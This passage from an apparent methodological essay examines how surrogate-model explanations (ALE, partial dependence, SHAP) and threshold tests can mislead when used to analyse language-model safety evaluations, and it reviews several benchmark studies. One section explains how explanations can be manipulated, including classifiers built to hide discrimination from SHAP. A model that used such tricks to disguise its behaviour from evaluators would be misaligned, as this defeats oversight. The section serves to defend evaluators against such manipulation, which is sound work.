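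Apley tested ALE on 200 rows in which two features were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂², using a fitted tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values because it relied on predictions for rows with a low x₁ and a high x₂, and the data contained no such rows. The ALE curve was close to the true straight line. He then repeated the test 50 times with neural networks and noisy outcomes. The ALE curves were always close to the truth, while many of the partial dependence curves were of little use. ALE also needs fewer predictions. It takes two per row regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence with 50 grid values takes 50.

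The method works less well if the feature has wide gaps, as model sizes often do. The lopsided table has no models between 13 and 34 billion parameters. With one interval for small models and one for large, the upper interval runs from 13 to 70 billion, and the step across the gap uses the 20 large models. The prediction falls by 0.40 for the 18 that are tuned and rises by 0.10 for the two that are untuned, for an average of −0.35. If the analyst had assigned the gap to the small models, the same calculation would have given +0.05. The step is also large, so the surrogate has to predict what 18 large tuned models would do if they were small, based on two real small tuned models.

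Interactions cause the disagreement between −0.35 and +0.05. Without them, every row would give the same difference. Apley shows that ALE recovers the right curves, up to a constant, when the surrogate is additive, and so does partial dependence. But for the product of two correlated features, the partial dependence curve is flat and the ALE curve is U-shaped. He considers it largely academic which curve is right, because curves for single features shouldn't be read alone when interactions are strong.

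### Refitting, grouping and residualising

An analyst can measure a feature's importance without extrapolation by dropping or shuffling the feature, refitting the surrogate and measuring the drop in accuracy. Conditional importance avoids refitting by shuffling the feature only among rows that are otherwise alike, for instance by swapping sizes among tuned models and among untuned models but not between the two groups. Hooker and Mentch found that these approaches rank features similarly. Refitting requires extra computing, while conditional importance requires a model of how each feature depends on the others, which is rarely available.

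Whether the model is refitted can change how features rank in importance. In data on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature looked important when it was shuffled without refitting the random forest, but quite unimportant when the forest was refitted. Other features probably carried much of the same information.

That result also shows the main drawback of refitting, which is that a surrogate refitted without one feature can partly replace it with a correlated one. In the lopsided table, a surrogate without size leaves 12% of the variance in the rates unexplained, and one without tuning leaves 26%. These losses add up to 38%, although a surrogate without either feature leaves all of the variance unexplained. In the balanced table, the losses would be 41% for size and 89% for tuning. An analyst who removed only one feature at a time in the lopsided table could conclude that neither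 mattered much, so Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features in pairs as well.

Grouping goes further and treats correlated features as one. Aas and colleagues propose Shapley values for groups of dependent features. An evaluator could group parameters, tokens, compute and release date as "scale and date" and keep safety tuning as a separate feature. The group's share is more stable than the shares of its members, but a developer can't use it to learn whether parameters or training text made the difference. If tuning is as closely tied to scale as in the lopsided table, it would have to join the group too, and the evaluator could no longer compare tuning with scale, which was probably the comparison that mattered most.

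Some analysts instead residualise a feature: they predict it from another feature and keep only the part that the prediction misses. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how honestly language models express uncertainty, removed the part of each model's accuracy that its size predicted, in a regression on 800 results. The variance inflation factor, which measures how much a feature's correlation with the other features increases the variance of its coefficient, was then below 2 for every feature. For size and tuning in the lopsided table, it is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8.

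Residualising one feature on another gives the second feature all the shared credit. A linear regression on the lopsided table gives coefficients of −0.15 for size and −0.35 for tuning. Residualising tuning on size changes the size coefficient to −0.43 and leaves tuning at −0.35. Residualising size on tuning instead gives −0.15 for size and −0.47 for tuning. The predictions are the same each time, but the apparent effect of size nearly triples when it receives the shared credit. A report that uses this method should state which feature was residualised and why.

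More data from the rare groups would help more than any of these adjustments. Many developers publish a model both with and without tuning, so evaluators could test both versions at each size, which would bring the lopsided table close to the balanced one.

### How explanations can be manipulated

If a surrogate's predictions for untested combinations affect its explanation, someone can choose those predictions to get the explanation they want. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts all 36 models in the earlier table. Let a be its prediction for large untuned models and b its prediction for small tuned ones. The partial dependence for size changes by (a − b − 0.5)/2 from small to large. With a = 0 and b = 1, size appears to lower harmful compliance by 0.75. With a = 1 and b = 0, it appears to raise it by 0.25. Testing the surrogate on models like those in the table will reveal no errors in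 either case.

Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated against real people but followed a harmless rule on the artificial cases that SHAP generates, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. The conditional rule prevents this trick in the example because it never uses a or b.

Hubert Baniecki and colleagues showed in 2022 that partial dependence can also be manipulated by changing only the rows used for averaging, while the surrogate stays the same. In the lopsided table, the effect of −0.15 for size is an average over 20 untuned models at +0.10 and 20 tuned ones at −0.40. If someone leaves 15 of the tuned models out of the averaging, the effect becomes zero. An analyst could do this by accident, for example by averaging over whichever models have complete records.

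These risks are greatest when a developer with an interest in the result supplies the surrogate or the rows. An outside evaluator can guard against them by asking for the full table, fitting a new surrogate and counting how many real models each part of the curve is based on.

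## When is a threshold real?

A sharp drop in a response curve can come from the surrogate, even when the data has no such drop, or from the scoring rule, even when the models' behaviour doesn't change sharply. This matters to a company that uses the drop to choose the model size above which it requires extra safety tests.

### Jumps, kinks and steep slopes

A jump is an abrupt change in the outcome, so models just below and just above the threshold behave differently. A kink is an abrupt change in slope while the outcome stays continuous, as when extra parameters help up to some size and then stop helping. A steep but smooth rise has no special point, so any exact cut-off on it is a matter of choice. A threshold can also be conditional, existing only at certain values of another feature. For instance, harmful compliance might drop at some size only in tuned models.

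| Shape | Partial dependence curve | SHAP dependence plot |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Vertical step | Two bands of dots at different heights |
| Kink | Continuous line that bends | Dots that follow the same bend |
| Steep smooth rise | S-shaped curve | Dots along an S, or two bands if few rows lie on the slope |
| Conditional threshold | Step whose height is an average over different groups | Several bands that shift by different amounts |

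Suppose untuned models comply with 60% of harmful requests at every size, while the rate for tuned models drops from 50% to 10% at 20 billion parameters. With equal numbers of models in all four groups, the partial dependence curve falls by 0.20 at that size, which doesn't match the change for either kind of model. The SHAP dots fall by 0.30 for tuned models and by 0.10 for untuned ones, even though size has no effect on the untuned models. Only the ICE lines show the correct changes, a drop of 0.40 for tuned models and no change for untuned ones.

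Averaging can also hide jumps. If the curve for each of five developers' models drops by 0.40 at a different size (3, 7, 13, 20 and 34 billion parameters), the average curve drops by 0.08 at each of those sizes and looks like gradual improvement.

A kink may depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose a safety score rises by 5 points each time model size doubles. On a logarithmic axis, the score follows a straight line. On a linear axis, the slope shrinks from 5 points per billion parameters between 1 and 2 billion to 0.16 between 32 and 64 billion, so the curve seems to level off after the first few billion.

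### Steps that come from trees

A tree that splits the invented tables on size has to put its step somewhere between 13 and 34 billion parameters. A rule that splits halfway between neighbouring values puts it at 23.5 billion, or at 21 billion if the analyst enters the logarithm of size. A rule that uses only observed values could put it at 34 billion. All these trees make the same predictions for the 40 models, so the data give no reason to prefer one position.

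There may be no jump in the gap. Suppose harmful compliance falls steadily, by 0.10 with each doubling of size. The rates at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters are 0.60, 0.51, 0.37 and 0.27. The best single split is between 13 and 34 billion, with a prediction of 0.56 below it and 0.32 above it. This split accounts for 85% of the variance between the four sizes, so a stepped surrogate can fit well even when the process has no steps. Boosting adds smaller steps, but the largest step stays in the widest gap.

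Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, treat a split as the location of the jump in the one-jump function that best approximates a curve. A smooth curve with a clear trend usually has such a split too. The split lies where the curve is halfway between its averages on either side, and the curve need not behave differently there than at nearby points.

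### Steps that come from scores

Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If three models succeed at each step with probability 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, they complete the whole task with probability 0.11, 0.35 and 0.90. Success per step rises by about the same amount each time, but success on the whole task rises by about 0.24 and then by about 0.55. The second increase matters to anyone worried about completed tasks, but it doesn't show that the third model has gained a new ability. An evaluator who also scored the separate steps would have expected it.

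A pass mark can also make a steady improvement look like a jump. If four models carry out 24%, 21%, 19% and 16% of harmful requests and the limit is 20%, the first two fail and the last two pass. A ceiling on scores can put a bend in the curve. If a test contains only blatant requests and every model above 10 billion parameters refuses them all, the curve goes flat at 10 billion, but harder requests would move the bend.

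Something else about the models may change at the suspected threshold. If one developer made all the models up to 13 billion parameters and a second, more careful developer made all the larger ones, the difference between the developers looks like a drop caused by size. Plotting a separate curve for each model family helps detect this, because the drop won't appear within either family.

### Emergent abilities and variation between training runs

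Researchers have argued about such effects since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities abruptly at certain sizes. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from scores with hard cut-offs, such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Continuous scores turned most of the jumps into smooth curves. But Schaeffer's group still reported emergence in 8% of the data sets with the most abrupt gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

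Later results are mixed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one analysis in which jumps persisted under smoother scores and another in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that many jumps come from luck in training. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't. The share of successful models grew mostly gradually with size. On a similar counting task, performance jumped suddenly as size increased with one seed and followed a nearly straight line with another.

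The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule hadn't created them. The experiments also revealed a real threshold. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful models appeared suddenly at three layers. But most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so a curve based on one run at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

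Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so for language models the team reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and continued training. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training mix, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around that level or above. These 80 models shared most of their initial weights, so models trained separately from the start may vary in other ways.

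An evaluation table usually contains only one training run of each model. Suppose the chance of learning to refuse a type of request is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four increasing model sizes, and the table has one model of each size. There is a 54% chance that the table will show a single change from failure to success as size increases. The change can appear between any two adjacent sizes, even though the chance of success rises evenly.

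### Testing a suspected threshold

A simple first test is to fit both a smooth and a stepped surrogate and compare their predictions on held-out rows. The analyst should hold out all the models of certain sizes rather than random rows. Otherwise, other models of the same size stay in the training data, and a tree can do well by memorising the average for each size.

In the example of steady decline, suppose the analyst holds out the 13-billion-parameter models. A straight line in log size correctly predicts their rate of 0.51, while a tree with one split predicts 0.60. If the rate had instead dropped abruptly from 0.60 to 0.30 somewhere between 13 and 34 billion, the tree would have been right and the line would have predicted 0.49. Real rates are noisy, so the difference will rarely be this clear.

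Segmented regression tests for a breakpoint more directly. With x as the feature (usually log size) and τ as the breakpoint, the models for a kink and a jump are:

kink: y = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − τ)

jump: y = a₁ + b₁·x if x ≤ τ, and y = a₂ + b₂·x if x > τ

The software tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Because of this search, a segmented model nearly always fits better than a straight line, even when there is no breakpoint. Analysts often correct for the extra flexibility by choosing the model with the lower Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each estimated parameter to a measure of misfit.

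AIC normally adds a penalty of 2 per parameter. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, show that this is right for the position of a kink, but that the position of a jump needs a penalty of 6, so ordinary AIC favours false jumps. A jump model has three more parameters than a straight line, one of which is the jump's position, so its extra penalty should be 10 (2 + 2 + 6) instead of 6. In a table of 40 models with normally distributed errors, the jump then has to reduce the squared error by 22%, where ordinary AIC would accept 14%. These figures are only a guide, because the derivation assumes a large sample. When Nakajima and Ninomiya reanalysed COVID-19 infections in the United Kingdom with kinks allowed as well as jumps, they concluded that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis may not exist.

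A breakpoint also needs an interval. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) fits two lines to a model's accuracy as the number of worked examples in the prompt grows from 0 to 128. It then redraws the test questions 200 times, refitting the lines each time, to get a 95% interval for the breakpoint. The paper also checks some of the plotted curves by eye, in case a gradual levelling-off has produced the breakpoint. Redrawing questions captures only the noise in the test, so an analyst with a table of different models needs to resample the models.

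The interval for the breakpoint should lie well inside the range of the data. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), a study of shared language-model servers, a straight line accounted for 1% of the variance across 120 runs and two segments for 54%. But the estimated breakpoint was at zero overlap between workloads, with an interval from 0 to 0.113. Despite the much better fit, the study therefore rejected a threshold inside the range, using a preregistered rule (one fixed before the data came in). The data showed a difference between no overlap and any overlap, which a yes-or-no feature would have described better.

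Intervals for a jump's position are easy to get wrong because the error shrinks at a different rate if the curve is actually smooth. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort, 2026) proves that when the jump is real, the error in its estimated position shrinks in proportion to the number of rows. When the curve is smooth, the error in a tree's split shrinks only with the cube root of that number. Eight times as many rows would cut the error to an eighth if the jump is real, but only to a half if the curve is smooth. Banerjee and McKeague warn that an interval that assumes a real jump will be misleadingly narrow if the curve is smooth. The usual bootstrap, which redraws the rows with replacement, doesn't fix this for tree splits. Drawing smaller samples without replacement does work in theory. In Banerjee and McKeague's simulations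 with an S-shaped curve and 75 rows, these intervals spanned about a third of the feature's range on average.

Banerjee and McKeague also give a policy example. A 1994 Florida law called for a limit on phosphorus in the Everglades that would prevent an ecological imbalance. In 340 observations of a sensitive plant, the best split was at 12.8 parts per billion, but a smooth curve showed a fairly steady decline with no abrupt change there. Two methods gave 95% intervals for the split of 8.5 to 17.1 and 7.1 to 26.1. Both intervals include the limit of 10 that the state's environmental agency recommended, but they also include many other possible limits. An evaluator who has to propose a cut-off for model size could likewise report a split as a summary of a gradual trend, with a wide interval.

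The strongest test of a threshold is to take new measurements near the suspected value. As the measurements get closer together, a jump keeps its height, while the differences between neighbours on a smooth curve shrink. In the example of steady decline, the rate drops by 0.14 between 13 and 34 billion parameters. A new 20-billion-parameter model would have a rate of 0.45, splitting that drop into 0.06 and 0.08. Training several models at each size would show how much of any remaining step is due to chance. Controlled size sweeps, discussed in a later section, are well suited to this. The change that some analyses find at 15 to 25% code in the training data needs the same check.

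### Groups of agents in 16 languages

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten language-model agents in an increasingly coercive scenario. The feature was the percentage of agents given a safety instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. One outcome was a "collective pathology" index built from keyword counts. It rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. A second index, for "dissociation", rises with monologue and protective speech and falls with sexual content.

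A pilot in Japanese with two runs at each of 11 percentages suggested a threshold, but such a small pilot can easily produce one by chance. In the main experiment in Japanese, the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 to 2.2, while pathology changed by about 1.5 in total from 0 to 100%. If the pilot runs varied as much, the typical error in the difference in average pathology between two neighbouring percentages was about as large as that total change.

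The main experiment had 15 runs at each of five percentages. Its largest step in Japanese was a rise of 0.75 between 80 and 100%. That rise was less than one and a half standard errors, and a test for curvature was not significant, though the step might look like a threshold on a plot.

Fukui then ran a larger study, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages at 0, 30, 50, 70 and 100%. The preregistered test compared a straight line with a line that could bend at 50%, and required the bend to improve AIC by more than 2. The improvement was 1.5 for pathology and −1.9 for dissociation, so neither index passed.

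This is a good test of the pilot's idea because the data were new and the criterion was fixed in advance, but the result for pathology was close. If the bent line has one extra parameter, an improvement of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, compared with about 0.75 for dissociation. The test also checked only one breakpoint, so it could have missed a threshold at 20% or 90%, particularly since there were no measurements between 0 and 30% or between 70 and 100%.

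Combining the languages may also have hidden a conditional threshold. The safety instruction clearly reduced pathology in eight languages and had no significant overall effect in the other eight, so combining them could have diluted a bend that occurs in only one group. Failing to find a bend at 50% also doesn't rule out a flat stretch at low percentages, so Fukui goes too far in concluding from the straight-line result that there is "no safe dose" of alignment.

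### Preference-tuning strength in three 7B models

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) looked for thresholds in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Pollanen treats a higher value of the training setting β as stronger preference tuning, although others usually describe β as the strength of the pull back towards the original model. He trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, with extra values between 0.006 and 0.015, where early runs had suggested a sharp change.

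In Mistral-7B, the score on logic questions was negative at most values, meaning the model tended to favour wrong answers. The score was positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, but slightly negative at 0.009. A measure of training instability fell by 37% between 0.008 and 0.009. The paper describes these changes as a phase transition.

The extra measurements near the suspected value strengthen the design, but they don't clearly support a jump. The three positive scores were 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15. At a β of 0.006, five seeds gave a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. Chance alone could produce scores about that far from zero, and Pollanen reports that the sign can change between seeds. A smooth hump with noise could produce a similar pattern.

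The score also averages only three questions. At 0.010, two had negative scores, but the third scored 2.38, which was enough to make the average positive. Calling the model capable of logic once this average passes zero treats zero as a kind of pass mark.

Pollanen considers a different experiment the main evidence against a scoring artefact. Five models trained at a β of 0.01 for 200 steps had an average logic score of 0.29. Five others, trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200, averaged −0.12. The p-value was 0.032 in a paired t-test and 0.0625 in a rank test, the lowest value that test can give with five pairs. This suggests that training history matters. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and earlier training could have a lasting effect without a jump at any value of β.

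The paper gives no interval for a breakpoint and no comparison with a smooth curve. Any threshold depends on the model, since the logic score stayed negative in LLaMA-2-7B and changed smoothly in Qwen-1.5-7B. The clearest result is probably the large variation between seeds in Mistral-7B at 0.006, which makes a single training run near that value a poor predictor of the next. At 0.006, the variance of Mistral-7B's logic score was 27 times that of LLaMA-2-7B.

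### A minimum size for safe behaviour

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 language models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, they found that overall scores rise up to about 4 billion parameters and then level off. They suggest that a minimum size is necessary for learning complex safety behaviour. The evidence is a plot of overall scores against size, without an estimated breakpoint or interval. The scores for two of the families are as follows (higher is better):

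| Model | Overall | Jailbreak robustness | Hallucination | Safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 59.0 | 54.5 | 32.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 63.5 | 62.8 | 37.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 73.4 | 98.6 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 74.9 | 98.8 | 70.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 76.3 | 99.5 | 71.5 | 85.6 |
| Gemma3, 1B | 61.1 | 53.5 | 33.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemma3, 4B | 65.4 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 93.2 |
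| Gemma3, 12B | 69.4 | 49.7 | 57.1 | 92.8 |
| Gemma3, 27B | 70.5 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 92.7 |

The Qwen3.5 curve does bend, and the axis is only part of the reason. Its overall score rises 9.9 points when model size doubles from 2 to 4 billion parameters, then only about 1 point per doubling. But a kink model estimates four parameters from only five model sizes, which leaves almost no data to test it. Gemma3's curve doesn't bend at 4 billion. Its score rises about 2 points per doubling before that size and slightly more per doubling between 4 and 12 billion.

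The overall score is an average of nine curves with different shapes. Three quarters of Qwen3.5's net gain between 2 and 4 billion parameters comes from two of them, jailbreak robustness and hallucination. Jailbreak robustness jumps by 36 points and then stays close to 100, so a ceiling causes part of the plateau. Gemma3 has no such jump, and in the Llama family the 1-billion-parameter model scores 67.6 while the 70-billion-parameter model scores only 47.8. The jump may therefore depend on something specific to Qwen3.5, perhaps a difference in how its developer trained the smaller and larger models.

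The safety alignment score, which measures how well models recognise and refuse harmful content, contradicts a general minimum size more directly. Models with about 1 billion parameters already score 94 to 97 in all three families, and Qwen3.5's score falls by 11 points between 2 and 4 billion. Deniz and colleagues have good evidence that gains from size shrink in some families after the first few billion parameters. But to show that safe behaviour needs 4 billion, they would have to find it missing in smaller models, and smaller models already show it on this measure.

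## Which model features have been linked to evaluation outcomes?

Few researchers have collected features of real language models, fitted a surrogate, explained it, and then trained new models to test the explanation. Liu and colleagues did all of this in their study of 92 open models, but their benchmarks mostly measure ability, and they say they did not focus on safety. Researchers who compare safety scores across models have mostly used tables, rank correlations and simple regressions, and several conclude that a model's developer matters more than its size.

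### The study of 92 base models

Liu and colleagues included only base models, which developers have trained from scratch to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests. The table therefore can't be used to study the effects of this tuning. They also left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The included models date from 2019 to 2024.

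The features fall into three groups. The first describes the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and the type of layer normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range). The second describes the documented training data, including the percentages of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text. The third comes from texts that each model wrote from an empty prompt. A language model sorted these texts by type, and it agreed with a human 86% of the time in a test on 258 documents. Where the training data were public, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated strongly with the share in its data (0.92). The correlation was weaker for code (0.68) and weakest for books (0.37).

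For each benchmark, the team fitted boosted trees with nested three-fold cross-validation. In each outer round, they held out a third of the models and chose settings such as tree depth by cross-validation on the rest. A model's score therefore did not influence the settings of the trees that predicted it.

The team chose the features greedily. They started with a model that used only parameters and training tokens, which they call the scaling-laws model. At each step they added the feature that lowered the average error the most, and they stopped when no feature lowered it by at least 0.0001. The errors below are in percentage points.

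| Benchmark | Error with scale alone | Error with extra features | Reduction | Main extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% | Share of code, layout of the network's blocks |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% | Shares of code, reference and academic text |
| TruthfulQA | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% | Web-like text in the model's output, share of English |
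| HumanEval (writing programs) | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% | Share of code, type of layer normalisation |

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, though by only about 3% on MathQA, a mathematics test. On Lambada, two features were enough to cut the error by more than a quarter.

These gains are less certain than they appear. The greedy search picked features by their error on the same models that the final comparison used, and a search over dozens of features will find some that help by luck. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ for TruthfulQA, but it comes from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same models. It shows that the gain doesn't depend on the seed, but not that it would hold for another set of models. The choice of software also matters. With LightGBM, another package for boosted trees, a single run with all features had an error of 2.61 on TruthfulQA,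 compared with 2.29 for XGBoost. That is a difference of 0.32, while the total gain from the extra features was 0.46.

### Code and web text

In the SHAP plots, the numbers of parameters and training tokens strongly influenced the predictions for every benchmark. Among the other features, the share of code in the training data stood out, and Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% as a compromise between programming and ordinary language. Most architectural choices had little effect. The type of layer normalisation had some, but this may reflect a model's age, since Liu and colleagues note that popular designs change over time.

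Models with more web-like output scored lower on TruthfulQA, which is the most interesting result for a safety evaluator. The paper's abstract describes this as a negative association between web data and truthfulness, but the feature in the surrogate is the share of web-like text that the model *writes*. The greedy search chose the documented share of web data for three other benchmarks but not for TruthfulQA. Gaps in developers' documentation may explain this, and the correlation of 0.92 between the two shares makes the output a reasonable substitute. But output is also behaviour, and a model that tends to write like a web forum may answer questions like one. In that case, the feature partly measures the outcome itself.

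### Training new models to check the findings

Liu and colleagues tested the findings on code and web text by training several 460-million-parameter models that differed only in their data. They stopped each run after 10 billion tokens, about a tenth of the training schedule's full length. Models this small get few answers right, so the team mainly compared losses. A lower loss means the model gave more probability to the correct answer.

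| Code in the training data | Loss on HumanEval | Loss on Lambada |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 |

As the surrogate predicted, more code in the new runs helped with programs and slightly hurt prediction of ordinary text. However, the improvement came at lower shares of code than predicted. The surrogate's predictions for HumanEval rose once code exceeded roughly 20 to 25%, whereas about 90% of the improvement in the new runs came between 10 and 20%, and there was none between 25 and 30%. The table of 92 models includes specialised code models such as CodeGen, which may have caused the later rise in the predictions. Liu and colleagues had also estimated that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone. The lowest share in their published losses is 10%, so the runs don't test whether 8% is better than no code.

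The truthfulness result only partly matched the prediction that models trained on more web data would be less truthful. The team trained models on 30%, 50% and 90% web data and measured how much more probability each gave to the best true answer than to the best false one. On the resulting loss, the model with 50% web data did slightly better (0.2342) than the one with 30% (0.2363), contrary to the prediction, and the one with 90% did worst (0.2462). Accuracy fell steadily, as predicted, from 28.86% to 28.40% and 28.03%. But the whole fall equals about seven of the benchmark's 817 questions, and the team warns that accuracy differences at this size may not be significant.

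Each mix had only one training run, so we don't know how much these losses would vary by chance. More web data also means less of everything else, so if truthfulness does fall, the cause could equally be the reduction in books and reference works. I think these runs weakly support a harmful effect of very high web shares and provide no evidence about shares between 30 and 50%.

### A check for publication bias

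Developers are more likely to release a model with a new design if the model does well, which could make the design look better than it is. Liu and colleagues checked whether noisy results tended to show larger benefits than precise ones, a sign that people may be picking out lucky results. They estimated the benefit of each design on about six benchmarks, holding parameters and tokens constant, and then used a regression to estimate the benefit without noise.

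The corrected benefits were small. Rotary position embeddings, which encode each word's position, added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2). A simpler layer normalisation added 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.8). This supports the view that architecture matters less than scale and data.

The check covered only architecture, so it doesn't support the results for code or web text. It also can't correct for the absence of models that developers trained but never released, a limitation stated in the paper.

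### SHAP is rare in studies of safety scores

As of late 2026, few or no studies seem to compare the features of many models by applying SHAP or partial dependence to safety scores. The TruthfulQA part of Liu's study is probably the closest. *PHRBench* and *SafetyRepro* apply SHAP to related outcomes, but they study prompts and test settings.

Other studies use the right features but explain a different outcome. Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel (2024), in *Beyond Data Quantity*, explained how well 14 versions of three multilingual models classified and translated text in 204 languages. They fitted separate surrogates for each combination of model series, task and prompting method, and model size ranked first among the features in 6 of the 12 cases. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* includes each model's full name as well as its size and family, so it also has redundant columns.

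The multilingual study also contains a mistake that safety evaluators could easily repeat. In the surrogates for BloomZ, a series of instruction-tuned models, the amount of instruction-tuning data had very low SHAP values. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues infer that tuning matters less than the original training. But those surrogates were fitted only to tuned models, so the feature can't show the difference between tuning and no tuning. A surrogate fitted only to safety-tuned models would likewise attribute no effect to safety tuning, however much harm the tuning prevented.

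Safety papers that use SHAP may use it for something other than linking model features to evaluation outcomes. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses it to find which words made a classifier label a prompt unsafe. Researchers who compare models tend to use regression. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), for example, predicts stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" from the type of prompt and from which of eight model releases produced the response. The regression can show that one release refuses more often than another. But it treats each release as a separate category and doesn't include features such as size or training data, so applying SHAP to it would reveal nothing more about the models.

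### Fabricated answers in 35 models

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how often 35 open models invent facts. His software generates documents from a database and then asks about people or details that the documents don't contain, so any specific answer is a fabrication. The rates below are for about 32,000 tokens of documents, with each model at its best temperature setting.

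| Family | Models | Total parameters (billions) | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 2 | Over 200 | 5–7% |
| GLM | 4 | Over 100 | 1–16% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Over 600 | 6–26% |
| Qwen | 16 | 4–480 | 7–57% |
| Llama | 8 | 1–405 | 27–50% |
| Granite | 3 | 3–32 | 43–78% |

Roig concludes from the fabrication rates alone, without a regression or other statistical model, that model family matters more than size. His best example is Llama 3.1, where the 70-billion-parameter version fabricates more often (49.5%) than the 8-billion version (40.0%). But the 405-billion version fabricates much less often than either (26.5%). He also says the Qwen models cluster between 20 and 27%, but nearly half of them fall outside that range. Among the 16 Qwen models, the fabrication rate has a correlation of −0.61 with the logarithm of total parameters, so size does seem to matter there.

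In the table, the GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models are all large and the Granite models are all fairly small, so some of the effect attributed to model family is due to size.

Shapley values would have helped here, because they can divide the credit between two overlapping features. A linear regression on Roig's rates, using the models' published parameter counts, accounts for about 41% of the variance with log size alone, 64% with family alone and 73% with both. Size therefore adds 41 points if it is entered first and 9 if it is entered second, while family adds 64 or 32. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 25 points for size and 48 for family.

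Roig's conclusion therefore holds up, with family accounting for about twice as much of the variance as size. Some of that lead comes from family having six categories, since randomly assigned labels would account for about 15% of the variance. The definition of size also matters. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, and if we count only the parameters used for each word, size alone accounts for about 19% of the variance instead of 41%.

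The ranking of families also depends on the test. With 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.6's best rate rises from 7% to 70%.

### Harmful commands to robotic health attendants

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested 72 models on 270 harmful commands for a robot in a simulated hospital room, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54% of cases. Averages by model family ranged from 14% for Claude to 81% for Llama.

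The study's regression covers only 45 open models, because developers of proprietary models don't publish their sizes. It is a mixed-effects model, which also estimates how much the family baselines vary:

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size + family baseline − 0.130 × release date

Size is on a logarithmic scale, and both size and release date are measured in standard deviations from their averages. An increase of one standard deviation in size is associated with a violation rate about 10 percentage points lower (95% interval 5 to 15), and an increase of one standard deviation in release date is associated with a rate about 13 points lower (95% interval 9 to 18).

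The estimated variation between family baselines was zero, though the paper warns that four families are too few to be sure. With zero variation, the model reduces to an ordinary regression on size and date, which treats differences between families the same as differences within them. Giving each family a fixed baseline would have restricted the comparison to models within the same family.

The regression doesn't cover the largest differences between developers. The median violation rate was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for open ones, and without parameter counts nobody can say how much of that gap is due to size. The study found no separate effect of family among four open families, but it couldn't test the developers with the lowest rates, so it doesn't contradict Roig.

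SHAP would have added almost nothing here. In a linear model with no interactions, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. For normally distributed features, the mean absolute values would be about 0.08 for size and 0.10 for date, the same ranking the coefficients give. The partial dependence curves would be straight lines. Letting the slope for size differ between families would be more useful, since all 17 Llama models had violation rates above 60%.

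The study's evidence on medical fine-tuning is easier to interpret because it compares 14 medical models directly with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical versions' violation rates averaged 3.4 percentage points lower, but only half of them improved, and the difference was not statistically significant. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model, since medical tuning made the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma less safe and the 27-billion version safer. The paired comparison shows this pattern without a surrogate model, though a surrogate could also flag it.

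### Helping to spread state propaganda

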